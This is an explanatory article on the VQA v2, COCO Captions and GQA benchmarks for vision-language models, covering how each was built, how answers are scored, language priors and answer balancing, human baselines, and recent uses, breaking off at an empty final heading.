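# VQA v2, COCO Captions and GQA: what the three standard tests of vision-language models measure, and where they fail to tell models apart

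## What are VQA v2, COCO Captions and GQA?

VQA v2, COCO Captions and GQA are large sets of photographs with questions or descriptions attached, which researchers use to test vision-language models (VLMs). These models take images and text as input and produce text. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), an introductory book, describes the usual design, in which a visual encoder turns the image into a series of vectors called image tokens, often one for each small square of the picture. A language model takes the question as input and generates the reply, while a connecting mechanism feeds it information from the image tokens.

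COCO Captions came out in 2015, VQA v2 in 2017 and GQA in 2019. VQA stands for visual question answering, and COCO for Common Objects in Context, a photograph collection from Microsoft. The VQA competitions won the 2025 Mark Everingham Prize, a computer-vision award, for "stimulating a new strand of vision and language research", according to the VQA project's website.

In VQA v2, the model gets a photograph and a question that a person wrote about it, and must answer in a word or two. *A Comprehensive Survey on Visual Question Answering Datasets and Algorithms* (Kabir, Haque and colleagues, 2024) reprints a typical question, "Who is wearing glasses?", which is asked about two similar photographs. The answer is "man" for one and "woman" for the other. Two such photographs form a complementary pair.

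In COCO Captions, the model describes a photograph in a sentence instead of answering a question, and a program compares that sentence with reference captions that people wrote for the same image. One reference caption reads "A large bus sitting next to a very tall building." Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015, *Microsoft COCO Captions*) told the writers to use at least eight words, describe all the important parts of the scene, and leave out proper names and guesses about what happened before or after.

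A program generated the questions in GQA from scene graphs, which list each image's objects, their attributes and the relations between them. For a photograph of a woman with an umbrella near a boat, one question is "What is the woman to the right of the boat holding?" To answer, the model has to find the boat, find the woman to the right of it, and identify the umbrella in her hand. Hudson and Manning (2019) compare these questions with the ones people wrote for VQA about the same photograph, which include "Why is the person using an umbrella?" and "Is the picture edited?" The human questions are more natural but sometimes have no clear answer. The generated ones cover only what the scene graph records, so GQA has no "why" questions and none that depend on reading a sign or on outside knowledge.

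### Why researchers made three tests

Each test was created in response to a particular complaint. For COCO Captions, the complaint was inconsistent scoring. Researchers had several formulas for scoring a caption, and Chen and colleagues noted that different groups' software for the same formula often gave different results, which made papers hard to compare. They set up a server where anyone could submit captions to be scored by the same program, and they kept the reference captions for the test images private.

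Models could answer many of the questions in the first version of the VQA dataset by guessing. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) had collected three questions for each image from workers told to stump a "smart robot". *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) found that "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is", and that answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" would score 87% without looking at the images. This was partly because the workers could see the image as they wrote, and people seldom ask whether there is a clock tower in a picture that has none. A regularity that lets a model guess correctly without the image is called a language prior. VQA v2 addressed the problem with complementary pairs, in which two images have different answers to the same question. A model that ignores the image has to give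 the same answer for both, so it gets one wrong.

Hudson and Manning thought the pairing only partly solved the problem. By their count it missed 29% of the questions, and it did not make the questions harder. Most needed little more than recognising an object. They classed 3% of VQA v2 questions as compositional, meaning that the answer depends on several linked steps, compared with 52% of GQA questions.

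The table gives the size of each test and the score people got on it. The image and question counts come from the VQA project, Chen and colleagues, and Hudson and Manning. The human score for VQA v2 is the one listed in *Achieving Human Parity on Visual Question Answering* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2021).

| Test | Year | Images | Questions or captions | Form of answer | Main score | Published human score |
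|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO Captions | 2015 | 164,062 | just over 1 million captions | one sentence | CIDEr-D, which compares weighted word sequences with those of the reference captions | 0.854 (5 references per image); 0.910 (40 references) |
| VQA v2 | 2017 | 204,721 | 1,105,904 questions | a word or short phrase | VQA accuracy, which gives credit by how many of ten annotators gave the answer | 80.83% |
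| GQA | 2019 | 113,018 | 22.7 million questions, 1.7 million after balancing | a word or short phrase | accuracy by exact match with one stored answer | 89.3% |

The three figures in the last column measure different things. The VQA v2 figure comes from comparing people's answers with one another, so some of the 19 points people lose are due to differences of wording. People score 95.48% on yes/no questions, where there is little room to disagree, and 67.97% on questions whose answers are neither yes/no nor numbers. For GQA, Hudson and Manning collected five answers to each of 4,000 questions and scored the majority answer, which removes most individual slips. The COCO Captions figure measures how closely one more person's caption resembles the captions others wrote for the same picture, so a good caption can score badly.

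This matters for claims of "human parity". Yan and colleagues' system scored 81.26% on VQA v2 in 2021, just above the human score of 80.83%. It did almost five points better than humans on the open-ended questions but more than nine points worse on questions with a number as the answer. Some of the lead probably comes from having learned which wording the annotators prefer, which no individual annotator is trained to do.

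Human scores also depend on the conditions of the experiment. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, showed 960 items from other visual question benchmarks to 153 people. Those who read the question first and then looked at the image for as long as they liked scored 14 points higher than those who saw the image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question. On one benchmark the gap was 24 points. Of the 20 models they tested, 13 beat the people who had 80 milliseconds, and 6 beat those who had unlimited time. Of the 101 benchmark reports they checked, 52 gave no human score.

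### Splits, and two kinds of score

Each dataset is divided into splits. Models learn from the training split, which includes the answers. Developers use the validation split to check their progress and choose settings, and the test split to get the final score. VQA v2 has 443,757 training questions, 214,354 validation questions and 447,793 test questions. GQA puts 70% of its questions in training, 10% in validation, 10% in test and 10% in a split for competitions, and it keeps all the questions about one image in the same split.

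A test split is meant to be data that nobody has tuned a model to, which is hard to guarantee when people can submit repeatedly. Agrawal and colleagues therefore divided the VQA test data into four parts. Developers may submit to the first without limit while they debug. Papers should report results on the second, called test-standard, and the third decides the competition. The organisers never publish results on the fourth, but a large gap between a system's score there and its test-standard score suggests that the system has been fitted to the public portion.

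A published score is fine-tuned if the model has trained on the benchmark's own training questions or captions, and zero-shot if it has not. The two are not comparable, and Hudson and Manning's experiments with a single architecture, the MAC network, suggest how much they can differ. Trained on GQA alone, MAC scored 52.1% on VQA questions. Some further training on VQA raised that to 60.5%, and a MAC network trained on VQA from the start reached 68.3%. A MAC network trained on VQA scored 39.8% on GQA before fine-tuning and 46.5% after, while one trained on GQA scored 54.1%.

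A 16-point spread from the same design on the same questions is larger than most differences between rival models. Some of the spread comes from knowledge of the subject matter, and some from knowledge of the test. Training questions teach a model how long an answer should be and which of two synonyms the annotators tend to choose, and the scoring does not accept synonyms. The system of Yan and colleagues picked each of its ordinary answers from a fixed list of 3,129 instead of writing them. A zero-shot model that writes "sofa" where the annotators wrote "couch" gets no credit, even though it identified the object correctly.

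The distinction between zero-shot and fine-tuned models is also not always clear. Yan and colleagues pre-trained their models on COCO's captions and on question-answer pairs from VQA v2 and GQA before any fine-tuning. A model pre-trained this way is not zero-shot on any of the three tests, even without a separate fine-tuning stage.

### Shared photographs

The three tests also share many of their pictures. COCO's makers collected photographs from Flickr by searching for pairs of everyday object categories and for types of scene. VQA v2 and COCO Captions both use that collection and its splits, so they have the same 82,783 training images and 40,504 validation images. Every validation image in VQA v2 therefore has five human descriptions in COCO Captions. GQA uses the images of Visual Genome, a dataset of detailed scene annotations, and Hudson and Manning trace those images to COCO and Flickr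 as well.

This pool of images is small. When Yan and colleagues combined COCO's captions, Visual Genome, VQA v2, the balanced version of GQA and one further question set, they got 9.18 million image-sentence pairs but only 180,000 distinct images.

So good results on all three tests are weaker evidence than good results on three unrelated ones. They show that a model can handle everyday Flickr snapshots with several objects, but are little evidence of how it handles charts, documents or medical scans. Leakage is also a risk, because GQA's rule of keeping an image's questions together does not by itself stop a GQA test photograph from appearing among another dataset's training images.

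### Who still reports them

Research on image-token compression regularly uses GQA. The open model LLaVA-1.5-7B turns each picture into 576 image tokens, which take time and memory to process, so researchers look for ways to drop or merge tokens without losing accuracy. They measure the loss on a set of standard benchmarks. *Are We Using the Right Benchmark* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used eight popular ones, including GQA but not VQA v2 or COCO Captions. Papers from the second half of 2026 still test this way, including *VisCo* (2026), *CoViST* (2026), *V-CoLA* (2026) and *Accelerating Multimodal Large Language Models with Prior-Corrected Token Reduction* (2026).

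Liao and colleagues compared four methods of compressing a model's image tokens with simply shrinking the photograph. Shrinking it to leave a quarter of the tokens lowered the GQA score of Qwen2-VL-7B, an open model, only from 62.3% to 59.2%. Just one of the four purpose-built methods did better, at 59.4%. The researchers concluded that many questions in general-purpose benchmarks such as GQA need only a low-resolution view of the scene, so those questions are poor tests of how well a method preserves detail.

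Work on very small models also uses GQA. In *Latent-Lens* (2026), a vision-language model passes its internal representation of an image to a small text-only model, which then answers GQA questions. *Latent-Lens* and *CoViST* both report GQA accuracy, but their scores are not interchangeable. *CoViST* requires the reply to match the stored answer exactly, while *Latent-Lens* uses its own selection of 2,400 test questions and accepts any reply that contains the stored answer.

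VQA v2 is still used in general test suites for small open models. In *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations*, the DatologyAI team (2026) ran 27 models, most with one to ten billion parameters, on 33 datasets, including VQA v2, which they labelled a "legacy baseline". Kang and colleagues tested 20 models, including recent commercial ones such as Gemini-3.8-Flash and gpt-6-luna, and took all their questions from benchmarks newer than these three.

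How useful a score on these tests is depends on what it measures and whether it separates better models from worse ones. A model may answer correctly because it combined the photograph with the question, or because it could guess the answer from the question's wording, and an answer may be marked wrong only because the model chose an unexpected synonym. LLaVA-1.5-7B gets 62.0% on GQA in *CoViST*, and Qwen2-VL-7B gets 62.3% in the experiments of Liao and colleagues. On MMBench, a multiple-choice test of about 3,000 questions, the same two models get 64.0% and 78.9%. Separate groups ran the two models, so small differences mean little, but a gap of about 15 points on MMBench and almost none on GQA needs explaining.

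The DatologyAI team call the two properties faithfulness and discriminability. A test can have one without the other. For example, a question may be impossible to answer without the photograph but so easy that every current model gets it right.

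## How was VQA v2 built, and how does it score an answer?

VQA v2 is a corrected version of the first VQA dataset, in which language priors affected many questions besides those beginning "What sport is" and "Do you see a". Goyal and colleagues found that "2" was the right answer to 39% of questions beginning "How many". In *Yin and Yang*, Zhang, Goyal and colleagues (2015) found that "white" was right for 23% of those beginning "What color are the".

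Some of these regularities come from the world. Most bananas are yellow, so a model can learn to answer "yellow" without using the image. Others come from visual priming. People wrote the questions while looking at the photograph, so they tended to ask about things it showed, and 98% of the questions beginning "Is there a clock" had the answer "yes".

Priming can also favour "no". Zhang and colleagues found 22 questions beginning "are there leaves on" about the clip-art scenes, a separate part of the first VQA dataset. Answering "no" to all of them scored 98%. Many of the scenes had trees in full leaf, but people asked about leaves only when the trees were bare.

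### How workers found the second photograph

The paired design began with clip art. Zhang and colleagues showed workers a scene and a yes/no question, and asked them to flip the answer by changing the scene as little as possible. For "Is a cloud covering the sun?", a worker could drag the sun into open sky. The question still had to make sense afterwards, so a worker could not get a "no" to "Is the woman sitting on a couch?" by deleting the woman.

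Photographs were much harder to edit, so Goyal and colleagues looked for a second photograph that already existed. They turned each photograph into a list of numbers using the second-to-last layer of VGGNet, an image-recognition network. Photographs with similar contents get similar numbers, so the distance between two lists roughly measures how alike the photographs are. For each photograph, they took the 24 others with the closest lists.

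A worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then saw those 24 photographs with the question and its original answer. The worker had to pick one for which the question made sense but the answer was different. A question makes sense only if everything it assumes is true of the picture. "What is the woman doing?", for example, needs a visible woman. Goyal and colleagues explained this rule to the workers and tested them on it before letting them start.

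Finally, ten new workers answered the question for the chosen photograph. Their most common answer became the correct one, so the label did not depend on the opinion of the person who picked the photograph.

The workers found a second photograph for about 195,000 training questions, 93,000 validation questions and 191,000 test questions. Goyal and colleagues kept the original questions and added about 18,000 extra items to the test set to help detect anomalous results. These additions increased the dataset from 614,163 questions to 1,105,904 without adding any photographs. The project also publishes a list of the complementary pairs, described on VQA's *Download* page, so anyone can check whether a model answers both halves of a pair correctly.

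### Why the balance has to hold for each question

Making "yes" and "no" equally common across the whole dataset would have been simpler, but it would not have stopped the guessing. Suppose a test has 100 questions beginning "Is there a clock", of which 98 have the answer "yes", and 100 beginning "Are there leaves on", of which 98 have the answer "no". The test has 100 of each answer overall, but a model that sees only the opening words, and no pictures, can get 196 of the 200 right.

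The important quantity is therefore the distribution of answers to a given question, which Goyal and colleagues write as P(A|Q), rather than the overall distribution, P(A). Asking the same question about two photographs with different answers changes P(A|Q) directly. It also weakens the priming, because the person who wrote the question was looking at only one of the photographs.

Goyal and colleagues measured the improvement with entropy, which is zero when one answer is certain and rises as the answers become more evenly spread. A yes/no question with a 98-to-2 split has an entropy of 0.14 bits, and one with an even split has 1 bit. They grouped the questions by their opening words, calculated the entropy of the answers in each group, and averaged the results, weighting each group by its size. The average was 56% higher after balancing. Among the sports questions, "baseball" slightly overtook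 "tennis", and the two together made up a smaller share of the answers, while answers such as "frisbee", "skiing" and "surfing" made up a larger one.

A model could still guess many answers in the new dataset from the question alone, without the image. When Goyal and colleagues trained such a model separately on each dataset, it scored 48% on the old one and 43% on the new one.

### Questions without a working pair

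Workers found no suitable photograph among the 24 for about 135,000 questions, or 22% of the original ones. Goyal and colleagues found two common reasons. Sometimes the object in the question was small, so photographs that looked similar overall did not contain it. In other cases a different answer was rare, as with a banana that is not yellow. They thought that showing workers more photographs would have reduced failures but made the work much more expensive, and that some questions would still have been impossible. For example, COCO may not have any picture for which the answer to "is the woman flying?" is "yes".

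These questions are still in VQA v2, each with a single photograph. They make up about 12% of it, because every question that workers paired now appears twice. Workers could not pair the banana questions because the answer hardly ever varies, so some of the easiest questions to guess are still unpaired.

In about 9% of cases, a worker picked a second photograph, but the most common answer from the ten new workers was the same as the old one. Either the ten disagreed among themselves or the person who chose the photograph made a mistake. If the 9% is a share of the questions that received a second photograph, then 29% of the original questions lack a working pair, including those that never received a second photograph. Hudson and Manning reported the same share.

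Pairing was imperfect even with clip art, where workers could move objects as they liked. About 20% of the items in Zhang and colleagues' balanced test set had no counterpart with the opposite answer. For 6%, the clip-art library lacked something the scene needed, such as rain. For the other 15%, the most common answer from ten people differed from the one intended by the worker who edited the scene.

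### How VQA accuracy works

People often answer the same question differently. In the first dataset, ten people gave an average of 2.70 different answers per question. Agrawal and colleagues therefore decided to give credit according to how many people gave an answer. They collected ten answers to each question, none of them from the person who wrote it, and asked for "a brief phrase and not a complete sentence". If n people gave the same answer as the model, the basic formula is:

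credit = min(n / 3, 1)

One match earns a third of a point, two earn two thirds, and three or more earn the full point.

Agrawal and colleagues considered more forgiving scoring methods and rejected them. Programs that measure how close two words are in meaning often rate "left" and "right" as similar, because people use them in similar sentences. Machine translation formulas such as BLEU compare sequences of several words, but 89% of the answers were a single word, so these formulas would mostly check for an exact match.

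According to VQA's *Results Format Overview*, the program converts answers to lower case, turns number words into digits, removes articles and most punctuation, and restores missing apostrophes before comparing them. It keeps existing apostrophes, because removing them would turn "girl's" into "girls", and colons, because they appear in times such as 2:50. None of these steps deals with synonyms or plurals, so "dog" and "dogs" count as different answers. The project corrected the spelling of the annotators' answers before releasing them, but the program does not correct a model's spelling.

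A public copy of the scoring code, signed aagrawal, converts number words only up to ten, so "eleven" does not match "11". It also cleans the punctuation in the annotators' answers only when they disagree, so if all ten wrote "t-shirt" and the model did too, the program changes the model's answer to "t shirt" and scores it zero. VQA (2021) announced a fix for inconsistent processing of this kind, which it expected to change scores by only about 0.1%.

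The final score also involves an average. The program leaves out one of the ten annotators, scores the model's answer against the other nine, and repeats this until it has left out each annotator once. If n annotators gave the model's answer, then n of the ten rounds leave out one of them and have n − 1 matches. The remaining 10 − n rounds have all n matches. So:

VQA accuracy = (n / 10) × min((n − 1) / 3, 1) + ((10 − n) / 10) × min(n / 3, 1)

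An answer that matches one annotator gets a third of a point in nine rounds and nothing in the other, for an average of 0.3. With two matches, it gets two thirds in eight rounds and one third in two, for an average of 0.6. With three, it gets the full point in seven rounds and two thirds in three, for an average of 0.9. With four or more, at least three matches remain in every round, so the answer scores 1. *The Wisdom of MaSSeS* (2018) gives the same four values for the official scoring tool. Descriptions of VQA v2 that quote only the basic formula therefore slightly overstate the score for three matches.

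The program averages the scores so that it treats models and people alike. It can compare a person's answer with only the nine others, so it also compares a model's answer with nine at a time.

### Two worked examples

Suppose the question is "What color is the couch?" and six people answer "white", three answer "off-white" and one answers "tan". Agrawal and colleagues note that all three answers could be correct for the same picture. A model scores 100% for answering "white", 90% for "off-white" and 30% for "tan". It scores 0% for "cream", although "cream" may describe the couch equally well.

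On a question of judgement, such as "Is this person expecting company?", five people may say "yes" and five "no". Whichever annotator the program leaves out, at least four of the remaining nine gave each answer, so both answers earn full marks. In less even splits, the minority answer still earns 90% when the split is seven to three, 60% when it is eight to two and 30% when it is nine to one.

This raises scores on yes/no questions across the whole dataset. In the first version, "yes" made up 59% of the answers to these questions, but always answering "yes" scored 71%, because it earned credit even on many questions where most people said "no". Zhang and colleagues gave the same explanation for their balanced clip-art test, where always answering "no" scored 64%. On VQA v2, always answering "yes" scores 61% on yes/no questions, so a model that gets 75% on them is only 14 points above that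 baseline.

Partial credit also weakens the effect of the complementary pairs. A model that ignores the image gives the same answer to both photographs. That answer can be the most common one for at most one photograph, but it can still earn points on the other. If nine of ten people say "yes" for the first photograph and three of ten say "yes" for the second, a model that answers "yes" both times scores 100% on the first and 90% on the second. Zhang and colleagues also tried a stricter rule for their clip art, which counted a pair only when the model answered both scenes correctly, and models that could not see the image scored zero.

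### How to read the human score

The published human score for VQA v2 is 80.83%. Agrawal and colleagues do not say how they calculated the equivalent score for the first dataset, but their explanation of the averaging implies that they scored each person's answer against the other nine and averaged the results. This is slightly harsher than the scoring of models, because a person's own answer does not count as a match.

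| People out of ten who gave the answer | Score for a model that gives it | Score for each of those people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0% |
| 2 | 60% | 33% |
| 3 | 90% | 67% |
| 4 or more | 100% | 100% |

For the couch question, the six people who said "white" each get 100%, the three who said "off-white" each get 67%, and the one who said "tan" gets 0%. The human score for the question is the average, 80%. A model that answers "white" gets 100%.

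On any question, the annotators' most common answer scores at least as high as the average person does, so a model that always predicted that answer would beat the human score by a wide margin. The system of Yan and colleagues passed the human score by agreeing with the majority more closely than a typical annotator does, which takes considerable visual ability but does not require seeing more than a person sees.

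Humans scored 83.30% on the first dataset, with 95.77% on yes/no questions, 83.39% on questions answered with a number and 72.67% on the rest. On a random subset of 3,000 questions, they scored 80.62%. Since the choice of questions alone could move the score by almost three points, the slightly lower human score on VQA v2 is not good evidence that people found the new pairs harder.

Agreement also varied with the kind of question. People scored 96% on questions beginning "Is there" and 86% on "What color", but 44% on "Where" and 22% on "Why". Agrawal and colleagues noted that answers can differ even when everyone is confident, because one person might write "happy" and another "joyful".

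They also gave people the same 3,000 questions with 18 possible answers to choose from. Scores barely changed on yes/no questions, but the average rose from 70% to 85% on questions whose answers were neither yes/no nor numbers. Having a list to choose from also makes a question easier, so wording explains only part of the 15-point rise. Still, many of the "errors" people make on the open questions seem to be correct answers in words that too few others used.

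### What happened when models moved to the new data

Goyal and colleagues used the new dataset to measure how much existing models relied on guessing. They tested three, including MCB, the winner of the 2016 VQA competition. MCB scored 60.36% when trained and tested on the original data, but the same trained model scored 54.22% on the balanced validation questions. Retraining it on all the balanced training data raised that score to 59.14%.

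The five points MCB regained don't by themselves show that balanced training taught it to look at the pictures, because the full balanced training set was also about twice as large as the old one. To separate the two effects, Goyal and colleagues trained MCB on a balanced set of about the same size as the original, and it scored 56.08%. So fewer than two of the five points came from balancing, and about three came from the extra data. They concluded that the models were short of training data.

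The initial drop of six points could also have two causes. Guessing worked less well on the new questions, and telling the lookalike photographs apart took sharper recognition. The breakdown by type of answer suggests that guessing mattered more. MCB lost almost 11 points on yes/no questions, where language priors had been especially strong, and only about three points on each of the other types. Goyal and colleagues had used VGGNet to find the lookalikes, which might have put models that use it at a disadvantage. Any such effect was small, since the two models that used VGGNet lost 6.8 points each and MCB, which used a stronger network, lost 6.1.

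| Training data | Test data | MCB | HieCoAtt | d-LSTM+n-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 60.36% | 57.09% | 54.40% |
| Original | Balanced | 54.22% | 50.31% | 47.56% |
| Balanced, about the original size | Balanced | 56.08% | 51.88% | 49.23% |
| Balanced, full size | Balanced | 59.14% | 54.57% | 51.62% |

The three models kept the same order in every condition, but the gaps between them widened on the balanced data, most clearly on yes/no questions. When Goyal and colleagues trained and tested on the original data, MCB was only 1.2 points ahead of HieCoAtt, the second-best model. On the full balanced data it was 5.6 points ahead. In the 2016 competition, the top four entries had been within 0.15 points of one another on yes/no questions. Goyal and colleagues argued that language priors had made very different models look almost identical, and hoped that the balanced data would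 make it possible to tell them apart.

Goyal and colleagues published a baseline score of 62.27% on the official VQA v2 test, using MCB. Four years later, a system by Yan and colleagues scored 19 points higher. It combined 46 models for general questions with separate components for reading text and clocks. The score rose most on questions whose answer is a number, from 38% to 72%.

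## How was GQA built, and what do its extra scores measure?

In VQA v2, workers had to search for a second photograph that changed the answer, and this failed for 29% of the original questions. Hudson and Manning avoided the search by generating GQA's questions with a program. It produced far more questions than they needed, so they could discard some until no answer was too common.

### From a photograph to a question

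Suppose a photograph shows a kitchen with a red apple on a white table, to the left of a white refrigerator. GQA starts with the photograph's scene graph from Visual Genome, in which each object has a box marking its position and size, and usually one to three attributes.

Visual Genome's annotators used their own words, so Hudson and Manning first standardised the vocabulary. They fixed typos, merged synonyms and dropped rare terms, which left 1,740 objects, 620 attributes and 330 relations. They also removed links that would produce odd questions, such as a woman "in" a shirt or a hand "hugging" a bear. Then they added facts that follow from the graph. For example, if an apple's bounding box was to the left of a refrigerator's, they added that relation.

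Annotators never list everything in a photograph, so a graph without a banana does not prove that the kitchen has none. Before using a question whose answer depends on an object being absent, Hudson and Manning ran an object detector with a low threshold, so that it reported even doubtful detections. If it still found no banana, "no" was a fairly safe answer. They used the same check to make sure that there was only one apple when a question mentioned "the apple".

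The program then fills in one of 524 question patterns. Hudson and Manning wrote 250 of these by hand and derived the other 274 from questions in the first VQA dataset by replacing some words with slots. For example, "What color is the apple?" becomes a pattern with one slot for the type of attribute and another for the object. Synonyms and optional phrases such as "do you think" vary the wording.

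A slot can hold a description as well as a single word. Instead of "the apple", the program can insert "the apple to the left of the white refrigerator", and the refrigerator could have a longer description too. The same pattern can therefore produce an easy question or one with several steps. Hudson and Manning blocked descriptions that give away the answer, as in "What color is the red apple?" They also avoided questions like "What is on the table?", which may have several correct answers.

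Questions with the answer "no" need something false to ask about, which Hudson and Manning call a decoy. For the red apple, the program can ask "Is the apple green?", and for a girl eating cake, it can ask whether she is eating ice cream. The program picks decoys that are believable in the scene, because a model could reject an absurd one without using the image. It also leaves out decoys that are too close to the truth, such as "pink" for something orange.

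### The program behind each question

Every question comes with a functional program, a list of the steps that lead to its answer. Hudson and Manning give this one for "What color is the apple on the white table?":

select: table → filter: white → relate (subject, on): apple → query: color

The first step finds the tables in the scene graph, and the second keeps only the white one. The third follows the "on" relation from that table to the apple, and the last looks up the apple's colour. The stored answer is "red".

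The last operation also determines which of five structural types a question belongs to. The table shows how people and the MAC network, the best model Hudson and Manning tested in 2019, scored on each type.

| Type | Example | People | MAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | What color is the apple? | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Choose | Is the apple green or red? | 94.3% | 70.6% |
| Verify | Is the apple red? | 90.1% | 75.5% |
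| Logical | Do you see either an apple or a banana there? | 88.5% | 70.0% |
| Compare | Who is taller, the boy or the girl? | 93.1% | 60.0% |

MAC did far worse on query questions than on any other type. Each of the other types either offers a choice of answers or can usually be answered with yes or no. People found query questions only slightly harder than the rest.

The programs also make GQA useful to researchers who combine neural networks with formal logic. *Distilling Answer-Set Programming Rules from LLMs for Neurosymbolic Visual Question Answering* (2026) translates the programs into a logic language. The resulting system always reaches the stored answer if it interprets both the question and the picture perfectly, so any mistake must come from misinterpreting the question or the picture.

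### How GQA's questions differ from VQA v2's

| | VQA v2 | GQA |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 6.2 | 7.9 |
| Questions about relations | 19.5% | 51.6% |
| Spatial questions | 8% | 22.4% |
| Logical questions | 6% | 19% |
| Comparisons | 1% | 3% |
| Compositional questions | 3% | 52% |

These figures come from Hudson and Manning. The tradeoff is that GQA leaves out questions that can't be answered from a scene graph, such as "Why don't the trees have leaves?" and "What numbers are repeated in the bus number?" People writing questions for VQA asked both of these about the same photographs.

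MAC's accuracy fell as the number of reasoning steps in a question rose, but it increased with the number of words. Hudson and Manning suggest that longer questions give a model more clues, which may let it avoid some of the reasoning about the image. For example, "What kind of fruit is it, an apple or a banana?" is longer than "What kind of fruit is on the table?" but leaves only two possible answers. A question's length is therefore a poor guide to how much reasoning it tests.

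### How the balancing works

The program generated 22.7 million questions, and many were easy to guess. Most tables are wooden, for example. To deal with this, Hudson and Manning gave each question two labels. The global label is the type of answer, such as colour. The local label adds the subject, as in apple-colour or table-material. They evened out the answers within each global group first and then within each local group.

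The local step matters because balancing answers across all colour questions could still have left nearly every banana question with the answer "yellow". VQA v2 needed balance within each question for the same reason.

Within a group, the program discards questions with common answers. Suppose there are 1,000 questions about what a table is made of, and the rule is that no answer may be more than twice as common as the next one:

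| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wood | 800 (80%) | 200 (50%) |
| Glass | 100 (10%) | 100 (25%) |
| Metal | 60 (6%) | 60 (15%) |
| Plastic | 40 (4%) | 40 (10%) |

The entropy of the answers rises 71%, from 1.02 to 1.74 bits. Always answering "wood" is now correct 50% of the time instead of 80%, but "wood" is still the best guess. The real procedure also limits how many questions the most common answers can take up together. Across the whole dataset, it raised the entropy by 72%. The figure for VQA v2 was 56%, but its makers grouped questions by their opening words, so the two percentages are not directly comparable.

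Hudson and Manning deliberately kept the answers in the same order of frequency. They regard an educated guess as a legitimate strategy, for people as well as machines, and thought that tests that deliberately change how often each answer appears might unfairly penalise models for learning something true. Guessing therefore still works on many questions, and a model without the images got about four in ten right. GQA-OOD, a later rearrangement of the data, tests rare answers separately.

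After balancing, Hudson and Manning reduced the number of questions of some types and removed near-duplicates, which left 1.7 million questions. They also kept the full set because one of the extra scores depends on it.

### The six scores

The main score is accuracy, the share of answers that exactly match the stored ones, measured only on the balanced questions. Stanford, which hosts the dataset, recommends that developers check their progress on a split called test-dev instead of the older validation split. Some widely used image features came from a network trained on all of Visual Genome, including GQA's validation images, so validation scores could be misleadingly high.

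Hudson and Manning added five other scores because accuracy alone does not show why a model fails:

- Validity is the share of answers that are of the right kind, such as a colour for a colour question.
- Plausibility is the share that make sense in the real world. The test is whether the answer occurs at least once with that object anywhere in the dataset. "Purple" is a valid colour for an apple but not a plausible one.
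- Distribution compares how often a model gives each answer with how often that answer is correct. Lower is better.
- Grounding measures how much of a model's attention falls on the relevant part of the image. Attention is a set of weights that determines how much each part of the input affects the model's output.
- Consistency measures whether a model also answers correctly the questions that follow from one it got right.

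The distribution score uses the chi-square statistic. For each answer, it takes the difference between the number of times the model gave it and the number of times it was the correct answer, squares that difference, divides by the second number, and adds up the results. In the balanced table group above, a model that always answered "wood" would score 400. One that gave 260 answers of "wood", 80 of "glass", 40 of "metal" and 20 of "plastic" would score about 39. A model could get a perfect score of 0 with every answer wrong, if it gave each answer as often as it should but for the wrong photographs.

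A model can also score well on validity and plausibility without seeing the picture. In Hudson and Manning's results, a model that never saw the images scored 96.4% on validity and 87.3% on plausibility, slightly better than MAC on both. The two scores can show that a model has misunderstood what kind of answer to give, but they are poor tests of its vision.

### A worked example of consistency

The programs make it possible to calculate which questions follow from which. If the answer to "Is there a red apple to the left of the white plate?" is "yes", then the plate must be to the right of the apple. Suppose a model answers three questions as follows:

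| Question | Model's answer | Questions that follow | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a red apple to the left of the white plate? | "yes" (correct) | 2 of 3 correct | 67% |
| What color is the apple? | "red" (correct) | 1 of 2 correct | 50% |
| What is the table made of? | "metal" (wrong, it is wood) | not counted | none |

Its consistency is the average of 67% and 50%, or 58%. The third question has no effect, because Stanford's definition averages only over questions that the model answered correctly. The model therefore isn't penalized for contradicting itself if it then answers that the table is wooden, or rewarded for agreeing with itself if it answers again that the table is metal.

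Under this rule, consistency can also rise when a model gets worse. If this model had got the colour of the apple wrong, its accuracy would have dropped from 67% to 33%, but its consistency would have risen from 58% to 67%. The two scores are therefore best read together.

Even weak models score well above zero on consistency. In Hudson and Manning's experiments, a network that saw the image but not the question had an accuracy of only 17.8% but a consistency of 62.4%. The few questions it got right nearly all had a limited choice of answers, and many of the questions that follow from those probably have the same answer. The model that saw only the question had a consistency of 68.7%. Hudson and Manning write that it contradicted itself almost half the time, but a consistency of 68.7% means that it got just under a third of the follow-up questions wrong.

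### The original results, and what came soon after

| Score | People | MAC |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 89.3% | 54.06% |
| Consistency | 98.4% | 81.59% |
| Validity | 98.9% | 96.16% |
| Plausibility | 97.2% | 84.48% |
| Grounding | not measured | 82.24% |
| Distribution (lower is better) | not measured | 5.34 |

The human scores come from majority answers. People could type any answer, but Hudson and Manning's interface suggested the most similar ones from GQA's list of 1,878, so the scores depend less on choosing the expected synonym than VQA v2's human score does. Errors in the stored answers may explain some of the 10.7 points by which the human score falls short of 100.

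MAC's high grounding score depended heavily on how the image was presented to the model. MAC received a list of objects that a detector had already found, so it could attend to a whole object. When Hudson and Manning gave models a plain grid of image regions instead, grounding fell to 43%.

Some of MAC's inconsistency came from errors in parsing the questions. When it received the functional programs instead of the English text, its accuracy rose from 53.8% to 59.7% and its consistency from 81.59% to 85.85%.

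Recognising what was in the picture seems to have been a bigger obstacle. *Scene Graph Reasoning for Visual Question Answering* (Hildebrandt, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes a program trained to find answers by moving from object to object along the scene graph. Using the dataset's own graphs, it reached 90.63% accuracy and 91.92% consistency. TRRNet, the best single model in GQA's 2019 competition, had to work from the images and scored 63.20% and 89.84%. The comparison is rough because the two were tested on different sets of questions. But with graphs that another model had extracted from the images, Hildebrandt and colleagues' program answered only 53.24% of open questions correctly, even counting only questions whose answer was in the graph.

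Consistency scores improved quickly in the competition, and they sometimes differed widely between systems with similar accuracy. HyperAI's *Visual Question Answering On Gqa Test2019*, a copy of the leaderboard, lists two entries with accuracies of 73.81% and 73.33% but consistency scores of 91.76% and 77.02%.

### What happened to the extra scores

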